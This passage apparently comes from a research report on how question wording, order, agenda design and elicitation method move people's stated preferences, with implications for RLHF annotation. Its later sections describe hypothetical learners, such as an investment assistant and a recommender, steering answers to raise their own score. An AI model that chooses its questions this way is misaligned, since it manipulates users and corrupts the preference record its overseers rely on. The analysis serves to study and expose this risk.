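Companies that train chatbots already guide their annotators, and more directly than these experiments did. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers collected comparisons for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. They wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers' judgements less than 75% of the time. They openly stated their aim: "we are aligning to our preferences". In 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement, although they too discussed hard cases with annotators in a chat channel.

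Instructions like OpenAI's specify which replies count as harmful, which gives the annotator part of what the learner is supposed to find out. The driving experiments were designed to avoid this. Someone trained in the regret rule can apply it whether coins are worth one point or ten, so the learner can still discover what coins are worth.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the annotators are for. Coyne argues that they may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about something, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. If they are extending the designers' judgement, detailed guidelines are proper, and the designers may overrule any answer they dislike. If they are providing evidence of what a community finds offensive, removing those who disagree with the designers destroys the evidence. If they are exercising authority, they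 resemble a small legislature and should be a representative sample of the public. Coaching them towards the designers' views would take away the independence that gives their decisions weight.

Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role separately for each quality. Designers could reasonably decide a chatbot's tone themselves, seek evidence on whether a medication dose is right, and let a representative group decide whether the chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. In the driving experiments, participants applied a scoring system that the researchers had given them, so their role was closest to extending the designers' judgement, and they served as neither experts nor representatives.

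Giving less guidance does not guarantee more authentic answers. Annotators told only to make sure that replies are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, their own views or those of the community. Coyne suspects that annotators disagree so often partly because they apply different standards, and calls for experiments on how instructions affect their judgement.

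### The demand for disclosure

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) object to presenting answers collected in this way as a free expression of human preferences. They describe RLHF as a cross between survey research and content moderation, because it selects people, questions them and combines their answers, and the result determines what a chatbot may produce. Developers tell raters beforehand what good behaviour means, then filter out or average away the raters' disagreements.

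D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that current RLHF pipelines fall short of established standards for surveys. Developers often fail to show that a question measures what they intend, or to define whose views the answers represent. The pipelines are also hard to scrutinise as content moderation, because the rules end up inside the trained model. After a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge whose values a system reflects, and they call for much more transparency.

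Serena Booth co-wrote both this paper and the driving study, so the two don't represent opposing camps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite the survey argument and accept that an interface always affects the answers. One can consistently hold that designers should guide people well and that they should publish how they did it. CNTR's *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), a post from a technology-responsibility centre at Brown University, adds that distortions can build up as a company picks raters whose preferences it finds agreeable, tells them what those preferences should mean, and then fits a model with assumptions of its own, which "may or may not preserve either their original or their skewed preference".

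Publishing a guideline is fairly easy because every annotator receives the same one. A learner that words its questions differently for each person has no such document, so its developers would have to disclose the questions it asked and the rule it used to choose them. But while disclosure lets outsiders see that a company taught its raters to prefer cautious replies, it doesn't reveal what the raters would have preferred without the teaching.

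### Who can check that only the expression moved

The researchers in the driving study had taught participants the correct reward function, so they could tell better answers from answers that merely fitted the learner's assumptions. They could also test whether the guidance had simply taught people the game better. If it had, the guided answers should also have fitted the competing rules better, but mostly they did not.

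Outside the laboratory, nobody has the correct reward function. Suppose a trip planner teaches travellers to judge plans by how they will feel at the end of the trip, and the share choosing plan X rises from 50% to 70%. The teaching may have helped people express what they already wanted, it may have changed what they want, or they may just be following instructions. In each case the planner receives the same answers, and they fit its response model better. If many of the travellers constructed their preferences only when asked, there may be no earlier preference to compare the answers with.

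Asking people whether they agree with what they were taught helps a little. In the driving experiment, people trained in partial return rated their agreement with the rule at an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), compared with 6.3 for regret. The partial return training therefore changed people's answers without fully convincing them. This supports the claim that the preferences people express can change separately from what they believe, but it also means people gave many answers they didn't personally endorse. In the game this was harmless, because the learner knew which rule they were applying and could allow for it.

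Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several sets of answers, each under a different rule, because each set carries different information. In a lottery, answers based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, while answers based on regret show that buying a ticket is a bad idea. Such data could also be used to partly check the guidance. If a reward function learned under one rule correctly predicts what other people choose under another, it is less likely to be a product of either form of teaching. The check would miss any influence that both forms share, such as a common explanation of the trip's purpose.

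## How far wording and question order move answers: evidence from polls and votes

Since the 1940s, pollsters have measured how much the choice of question changes the answers, and some of their clients have used that knowledge. Their experience gives a rough idea of how much a learner could gain by choosing questions for the answers it expects. A flying club is an even closer precedent, because two members modelled how the others would vote and designed the agenda accordingly.

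### Push polls, message tests and quotable results

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) lists the usual signs that a survey call is really a push poll. The caller asks only a few questions, all about one candidate or issue and nearly always strongly negative, and gives a false name for the organisation or none at all. The calls go to thousands of people who aren't a random sample. *Push polls*, a statement from the Insights Association, a research industry body, gives the usual length as 30 to 60 seconds. The campaign has little use for the answers, because the questions themselves are meant to sway voters.

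A message test can contain equally harsh statements, but the campaign wants the answers. The campaign typically interviews a random sample of 400 to 1,500 voters, asks about more than one candidate or both sides of an issue, and collects details such as age and education. *Forecasting Issue Elections through Message Testing* describes the usual order. People say early on how they would vote, before hearing any arguments, and then respond to a series of statements, most of them negative about the opponent. In effect, the campaign is building a response model, which it will use to write advertisements. AAPOR considers this legitimate as long as the survey avoids false or misleading statements and treats people with fairness and respect.

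Answers to a message test mislead when someone publishes them as public opinion. Monmouth University Polling Institute's *Adventures in Campaign Message Polling, part 2* (2010) mentions a campaign that released a memo of message-test results without the context. A client can also commission a survey in order to publish misleading results, and leave its leading questions out of the press release.

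Of these practices, a survey designed to yield a quotable result is the closest to rigged elicitation, because only it produces a false record. Its leading questions are hidden, and other people take the resulting number as a measure of what the public wants. Whoever paid for the survey benefits from some results more than others. A push poll may change minds, but it leaves no figures for anyone to rely on, and a message test leaves accurate figures about the effect of the messages.

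### A chain of leading questions

In a well-known scene from the BBC comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, Sir Humphrey Appleby, a senior civil servant, shows his colleague Bernard Woolley how to get a poll result for or against bringing back National Service, Britain's former system of conscription. He asks one series of questions about idle and undisciplined young people and another about war and weapons. Woolley says yes to every question, and so ends up first supporting National Service and then opposing it. Appleby adds that disreputable polling companies publish only the answer to the last question.

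In February 2024 the polling company Ipsos tested the two scripts in an online survey of 2,158 British adults (*Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters*). Half answered the first series of questions and half answered the second. Ipsos also worded the final question differently, asking the first group whether they would be in favour of National Service and the second whether they would oppose it. In the table, a "no" to the second version counts as support.

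| View of National Service | After the series in favour | After the series against |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 45% | 34% |
| Oppose | 38% | 48% |
| Don't know | 17% | 17% |

Support for National Service was 11 points higher after the first series of questions, enough to turn a 14-point deficit into a 7-point lead. The tables in Ipsos' *Yes, Prime Minister* (2024) show that 59% of former Conservative voters in the first group supported it, against 40% of former Labour voters. The effect of the questions was therefore more than half as large as this 19-point gap between the parties' former voters.

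Real respondents agreed less readily than Woolley did. In the first group, 81% were worried about teenage crime, but only 52% about young people without jobs, and 59% thought that young people would welcome some authority. In the second group, 79% saw a danger in giving young people guns and teaching them to kill, and 63% were worried about war.

It isn't clear how much of the 11 points came from the leading questions. More people said yes than no in both groups, and some people tend to say yes to whatever a pollster asks. Suppose 40% of the public supported National Service, 43% opposed it, and each version of the final question gained about five points of extra yeses. The results would then nearly match those in the table, even if the earlier questions had no effect. A third group with no leading questions, or two groups with the same final question, would have helped to separate the two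 effects.

Still, a questioner who only wants a result doesn't need to know which part of the script produced it. But the 27.5-point shift in the earlier example of plans X and Y now looks large. With a shift of 11 points, the learner would gain 1.1 points per person instead of 2.75, so it would have less reason to use the loaded question if that question had some other drawback.

Ipsos points out that British Polling Council rules require companies to publish all relevant questions in the order they asked them. Companies can still ask leading questions under this rule, but they can't publish the final answer and leave out the leading questions that came before it.

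### Changing a word

In the best-known wording experiment, published by Donald Rugg in 1941, one group was asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should "forbid" them. In the first group, 75% said the speeches should not be allowed, but only 54% of the second group said they should be forbidden. *Forbid Or Allow?*, an article by Frankovic, the director of surveys at CBS News, covers this result and some later ones from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study.

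| Topic | Would not allow | Would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy (Rugg) | 75% | 54% |
| Marriages between black and white people (1989) | 32% | 19% |
| A speech by an admitted communist (1989) | 35% | 34% |

The two verbs may not be exact opposites, because "forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" can suggest approval. *Not forbidding isn’t allowing*, which reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults, attributes the gap to indifferent people, who don't want to forbid or endorse something and so say no to either version. If that is right, about 54% of Rugg's respondents were against the speeches, 25% were for them, and 21% had no firm view.

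The choice of verb determines which side the last group is counted on. Someone who wanted Americans to look tolerant could ask about forbidding the speeches and report that 46% rejected a ban, while someone who wanted them to look intolerant could ask about allowing the speeches and report that 75% rejected them. Neither could change the result much on the question about the communist, where the two versions gave almost the same answer.

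The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the forbid/allow experiment in the 1970s, and others did so in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that a large replication project found the effect in 36 repetitions in ten countries and seven languages. So the effect is real, but its size is hard to predict. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) cites a meta-analysis in which the effect was large on average but varied so much that some experiments should be expected to show the reverse.

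With "allow" and "forbid", people lean towards no, but with most other pairs of opposites, earlier studies more often found a lean towards yes. Kamoen and colleagues ran twelve experiments in which Dutch readers rated texts by answering questions that used either a positive or a negative adjective. Only five of thirteen pairs showed an effect that was consistent across the experiments. For example, on a scale of about seven points, readers rated a text as 0.59 points more personal when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was. To exploit effects like these, a learner would have to measure them for its own questions and users, and a designer would have to do the same to correct for them.

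Schuman and Presser also tested adding a single attractive word. In 1974 they asked Americans whether someone who opposed all churches and religion should be allowed to speak in their community. Support was 65.8% with the wording "allowed to speak" and 71.7% with "allowed the freedom to speak". Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment four decades later with 23,370 people in eleven countries. Adding "freedom" again raised support in the United States, and also in Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries.

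Silber and colleagues argue that the word affects answers only where freedom is an especially prominent value, which they judged from surveys and the text of national anthems. Eleven countries is a small sample for testing this explanation. But if it is correct, a questioner could use an apparent failed replication to identify which audiences will respond to the word. A pollster has to pick one wording for a whole country, whereas a learner could use the word only with people likely to respond to it.

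### Changing the order

An earlier question can change how people answer a later one, even when the wording stays the same. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist reporters, but 73% said so when they were first asked whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness, which makes it awkward to claim a right for one's own side and then deny it to the other.

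Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, argue that this should happen only when people accept the norm, favour one of the two sides, and do not think of the norm until the second question. A 1947 experiment on political campaign donations fits this account. When each question was asked first, Americans were more willing to permit donations by labour unions (23%) than by businesses (14%). When each was asked second, support for union donations fell to 16% and support for business donations rose to 24%.

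Stark and colleagues repeated the donations experiment in eleven samples from ten countries between 2013 and 2015. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, where people still favoured unions, support for business donations was about four to six points higher when that question came second, roughly half the original effect. Asking about union donations second clearly lowered support for them only in the United States and Canada. In Denmark and Taiwan, where people favoured businesses, support for union donations rose by about five points when that question came second. Where people rated the two alike, as in Germany, Norway and Sweden, the order made no reliable difference. A questioner who knew which side people preferred could have predicted much of this pattern, including the reversal in Denmark and Taiwan.

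The effect for the question about communist reporters has replicated less well. Schuman and Presser already found a much smaller effect in 1980. In the replication project that Silber and colleagues describe, which usually replaced the communist countries with North Korea, only 36% of the 36 samples showed a significant effect in the expected direction. The pooled samples showed a clear effect, and it varied between samples no more than chance would explain. There is probably still a real but modest effect, too small to be significant in most single samples.

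Another of Schuman and Presser's order effects has lasted much better. They asked whether abortion should be legal for a married woman who doesn't want more children, and whether it should be legal if there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Support in the married woman's case was 60.7% when that question came first and 48.1% when it came second. Support in the case of a defect was much the same in either order.

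When Stark and colleagues repeated this experiment in 14 samples from 12 countries, the drop was statistically significant in 12 of the samples. It was about 10 points in one American sample, 13 in Britain and 21 in both German samples. It was only 3 points in Sweden, where more than nine in ten people supported legal abortion in both question orders. There was no effect in Japan, and the 5.5-point drop in a second American sample could have been due to chance.

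Researchers still disagree about the cause of this order effect. Wanting no more children may seem a weaker reason for abortion after people have thought about a serious birth defect, or people may assume that the second question excludes the case they have just discussed. Both explanations require people to see a defect as a much better reason for abortion, yet the effect also appeared in Scandinavian countries where that condition did not hold. A learner could exploit the effect without knowing its cause, after seeing enough answers in each order.

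### Invented topics and familiar ones

Wording and question order can move answers most when people know nothing about the subject. The extreme case is a 1947 survey question about the Metallic Metals Act, a law that doesn't exist. Sam Gill, a market researcher, offered four answers, from "a good move" for the United States to "no value at all", and reported that 70% of respondents chose one of them. This is the standard example of a non-attitude, but it is weak evidence. Gill's magazine article gave no sample size, and Schuman and Presser couldn't find any documentation of the study and suggested treating it as an anecdote. Their own experiments found that people do give opinions on made-up subjects, though less often than Gill's figure implies.

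Krosnick and Schuman (1988) note in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* that researchers often assume wording and order have less effect on people whose attitudes are intense, important to them or certain. Some polling results fit this assumption. Frankovic writes that early in the Iraq war, more Americans said it had been worth the costs when the question mentioned "removing Saddam Hussein" than when it mentioned "the result of the war". In later polls the difference was small or absent, perhaps because people had made up their minds about the war by then. CBS also found no effect from calling a candidate "Hillary Clinton" or "Hillary Rodham Clinton".

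Abortion is one of the most familiar political questions, yet question order moved support for it by ten points or more in most of the countries where Stark and colleagues tested this. Order may matter here because a person can have a firm general view on abortion and still be unsure about a particular case. More educated respondents were just as affected. A learner may therefore be able to steer more than trivial preferences.

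Frankovic also notes that double-digit differences are the exception. This is reassuring when a pollster writes one careful question, but less so when the questioner can try many versions. If one rewording in twenty moved answers by ten points, a learner that tested a hundred would have about five to choose from. Textbooks similarly select experiments with striking results, so the famous ones are a better guide to what a questioner might find by searching than to the effect of wording on the average question.

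### Designing the agenda

A committee's agenda is a series of questions, and whoever writes it can influence the outcome without using loaded words. Plott and Levine (1978) describe doing this in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*. They belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Preliminary meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly about those that remained. The club would meet once to decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

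The club had too many possible fleets to vote on each one. An agenda could instead divide the fleets into groups, let the members choose a group, and then divide that group again. Plott and Levine modeled how members would vote on such groups, and used the model to design an agenda that would lead to the fleet they wanted. The club chose that fleet.

An invented example with three options shows how this can work. A club of 100 members will buy one small, medium or large aircraft. Forty members like the small one best, then the medium, then the large. Thirty-five have the opposite order. The other twenty-five like the medium one best, then the large, then the small. In head-to-head votes, the medium aircraft would beat the small one by 60 to 40 and the large one by 65 to 35. Suppose the agenda first has members choose between one aircraft and the other two as a group, and each member votes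 for the side that includes their favourite.

| First vote | Result | Second vote | The club buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, or one of the other two? | 40–60 | Medium beats large, 65–35 | Medium |
| Large, or one of the other two? | 35–65 | Medium beats small, 60–40 | Medium |
| Medium, or one of the other two? | 25–75 | Large beats small, 60–40 | Large |

A member who wants the large aircraft can therefore get it by proposing that the club vote on the medium one first. The questions on that agenda are neutral and the members vote sincerely, but the club buys an aircraft that 65 of them like less than the medium one it rejected. The agenda-setter's power is limited, though, since no agenda in the table leads to the small aircraft, which would lose to either of the others.

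The trick also depends on how members choose between groups. Some might vote against the side with the aircraft they like least. In the first vote of the third agenda, each member's least favourite is on the side with two aircraft, so a member who votes this way will always choose the medium one. If such voters are spread evenly through the club and make up more than a third of it, the medium aircraft wins the first vote and the club buys it. Members who look ahead can also defeat the plan. The forty who like the small aircraft best could see that it would lose the second vote, and so vote for the medium one in the first.

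Designing an agenda requires knowing what people want and having a model of how they will respond to the agenda. Plott and Levine used a model that assigned probabilities to the decision rules each member might follow, so they didn't have to know exactly how any one member would vote.

The club might have chosen the same fleet under a different agenda, so its vote alone doesn't prove that the agenda made the difference. Plott and Levine therefore ran experiments with other groups, which led them to conclude that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". Controlling the agenda appeared to be enough to control a group's decision within some range of circumstances, but they didn't yet know the limits of that range.

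The aircraft example relies on disagreement between voters, so it applies most directly to a learner that combines many people's answers. One person with a clear ranking who always picks the group containing their favourite will reach it through any sequence of questions. But someone who picks groups to avoid their worst option can be led away from their best one. Suppose a traveller most wants a hotel by a lake, would accept one in the city, and dreads the one at the airport. If the trip planner first asks "In the city or outside it?", the traveller may say "in the city" to rule out the airport, and the planner will never offer the lake hotel.

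## How far the method of asking decides which preference is recorded

A questioner who avoids loaded words still has to decide what kind of answer to ask for. A trip planner can ask which of two hotels a traveller prefers, how much each is worth to them, or how many stars each deserves. A traveller who had one settled ranking and reported it perfectly would rank the hotels the same way by all three methods. But psychologists have found many pairs of options that people tend to rank one way when they choose between them and the other way when they name a price for each.

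### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known pairs of bets come from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971). In one pair, the first bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The second gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 for the first and $3.94 for the second.

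In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet they would rather play in each of six such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the bet with the likely win 51% of the time but gave it the higher price only 12% of the time.

The money in that experiment was imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also ran a version with 14 people who played the bets for cash. Then they took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game with a roulette wheel and players staked their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports the results from 44 players, seven of whom were dealers in the city.

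| Setting | Price people named | After choosing the likely win, priced the long shot higher | After choosing the long shot, priced the likely win higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, imaginary money | Selling | 83% | 6% |
| Students, imaginary money | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| Students, real money | Selling | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, real money | Selling | 81% | 10% |

The casino players may have set high prices on the long shots just to keep them and enjoy the gamble, but that motive does not explain their answers about losing bets. They also faced pairs of bets that would lose money on average, and named the price they would pay to get out of each bet. One bet in each pair carried a small chance of a large loss, and the other a larger chance of a small loss. When players chose the bet with the large possible loss, 76% of the time they then offered more to get out of it than to get out of the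 other bet. Players who only wanted to keep gambling would have offered less to get out of it.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They designed experiments to control for a long list of alternative explanations, such as weak incentives and confusion about the task. The reversals persisted, and were if anything more common when people played for money. Collins and James (2015) also describe the effect as robust to these changes in method.

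### Why the answer scale matters

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. The long shot needs a much larger adjustment than the likely win, which needs hardly any. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged 7 cents below the bets' average payoffs for the likely wins and $3.56 above them for the long shots. In the version with real money, one participant defended his price for a long shot by saying it was less than half the prize, although his chance of winning was only 7 in 36.

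From this they hypothesized more generally that people give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Psychologists now call this scale compatibility. Stating a price in dollars, for example, draws attention to the prize, which is also in dollars. They suggested that a used-car buyer making a counter-offer might similarly give too much weight to the asking price and too little to the car's condition.

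A small formula shows when this reverses a ranking. Suppose the long shot is three units better on prize and two units worse on probability, and a person gives weight w to the prize and 1 − w to the probability. The long shot ranks higher if 3w > 2(1 − w), which simplifies to w > 0.4. If w is 0.35 when the person chooses and 0.5 when they name a price, the two methods give opposite rankings. For a pair whose threshold is 0.2 or 0.7 instead of 0.4, both methods would give the same ranking.

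A questioner can therefore look for pairs of bets on which people's preferences are likely to flip. In the experiment with buying prices, which used 49 pairs, the size of the possible losses strongly predicted which bet people chose but not their prices. The ratio of the prizes helped to predict the prices but not the choices. In the pair that produced the most reversals, from 40 of 66 people, the long shot had a larger loss and a much larger prize than the other bet.

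Scale compatibility also implies that changing the unit changes the ranking. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, tested this with about 150 people for lotteries and another 150 for delayed payments. A typical pair of lotteries was a 98% chance of $4.50 and a 23% chance of $19.50, and a typical pair of payments was $8.25 in 30 days and $24 in 630 days.

| Method | Lottery that came out ahead | Payment that came out ahead |
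|---|---|---|
| Choose between the two | Safer | Sooner |
| Say what sum of money now is as good | Riskier | Later |
| Say what chance of $24, or what wait for $27.50, is as good | Safer | Sooner |

Shubatt and Yang argue instead that people value an option near the middle of a list of prices when they find it hard to compare with those prices, and that long shots are harder to compare with sure sums of money than likely wins are. Participants reported 56% more uncertainty about the riskier lotteries than the safer ones when valuing them in money, and 16% less when valuing them in probabilities. Both explanations predict the flips in the table, so the reports of uncertainty are better evidence for this one. If Shubatt and Yang are right, a questioner could also raise the recorded value of a long shot by adding higher prices to the list.

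The effect also occurs outside gambling. Direct choice is biased too, because people who choose tend to give extra weight to whichever attribute seems most important. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* describes a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues of two programmes for a polluted beach. Of the 104 people who chose between them, 48% took the first. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% gave answers that implied they preferred the first.

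### Whether careless choices could explain the reversals

In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) argue that a gap between choices and prices doesn't prove that the method changed anyone's preference. If most people slightly preferred the long shot, but chose carelessly and priced carefully, their choices would split almost evenly while their prices clearly favoured the long shot.

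In their model, each person has one true value for a lottery, y\*. The person chooses a sure sum y over the lottery if y is greater than y\* plus a random error. When asked to price the lottery, the person states y\* plus a different random error. If both errors are symmetric around zero, anyone who is more likely than not to favour the sure sum by one method is also more likely than not to favour it by the other. The same rule holds for a whole population if true values are symmetrically distributed and unrelated to the errors. Stable preferences could then lead 55% of people to favour the sure sum by choice and 95% by price, but not 60% and 30%, apart from sampling error.

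O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this test to 323 earlier experiments. In 72% of them, the safer option did better when people chose between the options than when they valued each one, as the classic finding predicts. But the result was statistically incompatible with stable preferences in only 20%.

The first experiment with students also comes surprisingly close to passing. If only 12% of the students truly preferred the likely win, and all of them priced without error but chose by tossing a coin, 44% of their answers would combine a choice of the likely win with a higher price for the long shot. The actual figure was 42.5%. But it seems unlikely that either these students or the group that played for cash chose at random. The students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), and their ratings were about as high when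 their prices later contradicted their choices. The group that played for cash made each choice three times and was reminded of its earlier answers before the last.

O'Donoghue and colleagues reached a different answer using richer data, in which the same people had both chosen and stated values for a series of sums. This allowed them to estimate the average preference behind each method. They rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of experiments, although their test assumes that preferences and errors follow normal distributions. The difference between the methods had no consistent direction overall. When people compared a sure sum with a lottery, their choices were usually more cautious than their valuations if the lottery had two possible outcomes, and usually less cautious if it had three.

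A questioner that wants a particular record can exploit a gap between methods whether it comes from noise or from a change in weights. The cause matters more to a designer trying to correct for the gap, because if it is noise, there is a stable preference to recover. Steering is harder because the gap has no consistent direction. The questioner can't assume that prices will favour the riskier option, and would have to learn which option each type of question favours.

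### Values that follow an arbitrary number

A number in the question can also change a valuation, and psychologists call such a number an anchor. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. For a cordless keyboard, the 20% of students with the lowest numbers offered $16 on average, and the 20% with the highest offered $56.

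The students' ranking of the products was much more stable than the amounts they offered. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. This limits how much an anchor can change the result when one person compares similar products, but anchors can have more effect when a questioner combines answers from different people. Students with the highest numbers offered $26 for the trackball, more than students with the lowest numbers offered for the keyboard. A survey that asked separate groups about each product, using high numbers for one and low numbers for the other, could therefore record the reverse of the ranking that nearly everyone holds.

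Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, settle on a value within it when they first have to decide, and then keep their later answers consistent with that decision. To test whether first-hand experience would prevent this, they played 132 people an unpleasant noise, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then named the payment they would need to hear noises of different lengths. Those who had been asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who had been asked about 10 cents.

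Later replications have been mixed. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only weak anchoring when people valued ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect than the original. A threefold difference in value is therefore a poor guide to how much a random number will change people's valuations. A number that looks informative, such as a suggested price, may well have more influence.

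### Naming a price or accepting one

Surveys often ask what people would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner river. They can ask an open-ended question ("What is the most you would pay?") or name a price and ask for a yes or no. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe both forms for experiments with real goods, where a randomly drawn price determines whether the person buys. In theory, people do best by answering honestly in either form.

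Yes/no questions about environmental goods have usually produced higher values than open-ended ones. One possible reason is that people find a range of prices acceptable. Suppose a hundred people would each regard anything from $5 to $30 as a fair price for a bottle of wine. They all say $15 when asked to name a price, but half say yes when asked whether they would pay $25, because that is within their range. The yes/no question therefore records fifty people, all answering honestly, as willing to pay $25, while the open-ended question records none.

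The price in a yes/no question can also act as an anchor. Ariely and colleagues cite two earlier studies of public goods in which a higher price in an initial yes/no question led people to state higher values afterwards. A questioner that first asks "Would you pay $200 a night?" and then asks for the traveller's maximum may get a higher figure than one that asks only for the maximum.

People can choose differently between the same two options depending on what other choices they see alongside them. O'Donoghue and colleagues review a small group of experiments in which some people made a single choice between two lotteries, and others saw the same choice as one row in a list of prices. People chose the safer lottery more often when they saw the choice alone.

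### Ratings that follow the system's own prediction

Recommender systems often show people a guess at how much they will like something. In 2003, Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to rate films they had rated before. The site showed its real prediction for some films and a prediction one star higher or lower for others. The new ratings moved towards whatever prediction the users saw. Users partly noticed, since they thought less of the system when its predictions were distorted.

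Those users might have been easier to sway because their memories of the films had faded. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by asking people to rate a television programme immediately after watching it. Arbitrary predictions still shifted the ratings, and larger distortions generally shifted them more.

A system that learns from ratings people give after seeing its predictions will overestimate its own accuracy. Suppose it predicts four stars for a film that someone would otherwise give three, and seeing the prediction moves the rating a third of the way toward four. The system records 3.33 stars, so its error appears to be 0.67 instead of 1, even though its record of the person's taste has become less accurate. Training the system to reduce that apparent error would reward it for showing its prediction before asking for a rating.

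### Selecting the method that gives the wanted answer

An assistant might help people choose between a safe investment and a speculative one, and score ten points more when it records a preference for the speculative one. If its clients answered like the students in the first betting experiment, it would record that preference for 49% of them if it asked which investment they would rather have, and for 88% if it asked what each is worth to them. Asking for prices instead of choices would raise its score by an average of 3.9 points per person. By the same calculation, a questioner would have gained 1.1 points per person by asking the leading questions about National Service.

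If the assistant earned more from the safe investment, it could ask clients to choose between the investments, or ask what chance of winning a fixed prize they would value as much as each one. None of these questions contains a loaded word, and clients can answer all of them honestly. The assistant could also defend whichever method it used, because researchers disagree about which is best. Some economists treat direct choice as the gold standard, while others rely on valuations because each valuation gives more information than a choice.

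Clients who answer by only one method never see a contradiction, and if they did, it would not be obvious how to correct the record. In the first betting experiment, the bet people chose was not the one they priced higher in about 46% of cases. Goldin and Reck's approach would treat answers that stayed the same under both methods as genuine preferences, but it would leave that 46% unresolved. In those cases, the questioner's method determines which preference is recorded.

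The method of asking matters much less when one option is better in every respect, because changing the weights can't reverse the ranking. The assistant's advantage comes from pairs that are close in overall value but very different in kind, such as a small sure gain and a large uncertain one. Choices between investments, insurance policies or medical treatments often take this form.

The betting experiments do not show whether the same gap appears in the ratings used to train chatbots. Ghafouri and colleagues cite them as a case of people choosing one option and rating the other higher, but they compared choices with prices. In earlier work, Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depended mostly on the probabilities.

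### Whether experience and incentives remove the effect

Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which treats many of these effects as signs of inexperience. On this view, people have underlying preferences from the start but respond impulsively when a task is unfamiliar. With practice, feedback and real consequences, they find out what they want and their answers become consistent. A questioner could therefore exploit the method of asking only until people had discovered their preferences.

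Some evidence supports him. Collins and James note that James Cox and David Grether reduced reversals in 1996, in experiments that used repeated markets. At trading-card shows, List studied a related effect, people's reluctance to give up something they already own. He gave visitors one of two similarly valued items and offered to swap it for the other. Ordinary collectors mostly kept what they had, whereas dealers swapped about as often as people with no attachment to either item would. In later work with mugs and chocolate bars, experienced traders again showed little attachment, although they didn't normally trade these goods.

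Money alone seems to reduce these effects much less than repeated trading does. Grether and Plott's participants still reversed their preferences when they played for real money, and so did the casino players, whose games lasted between one and four hours. Ariely and colleagues report that anchoring did not fade as people gained experience of the noise, although the weaker replication makes that result less certain.

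Consistent answers might not be evidence of a discovered preference either. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people remember their first decision and try to stay consistent with it. If so, their later answers will look orderly even if an arbitrary number determined the first one. If people who started with different anchors ended up with the same values after repeated trading, that could be evidence that they had discovered a preference.

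Plott's reply is most convincing for decisions that people make often and can judge by the results. Someone who orders groceries through an assistant every week will notice when the expensive coffee isn't worth the price they named. A person choosing a pension or a medical treatment may decide only once and learn years later, if ever, how the alternative would have turned out. Inconsistent choices can also lose people money in a market, whereas inconsistent answers to a questionnaire do not. Lichtenstein and Slovic observe that people who use rough methods of pricing assume that the world "is not designed to take advantage" of them. That assumption fails when a learner picks its questions to produce particular answers.

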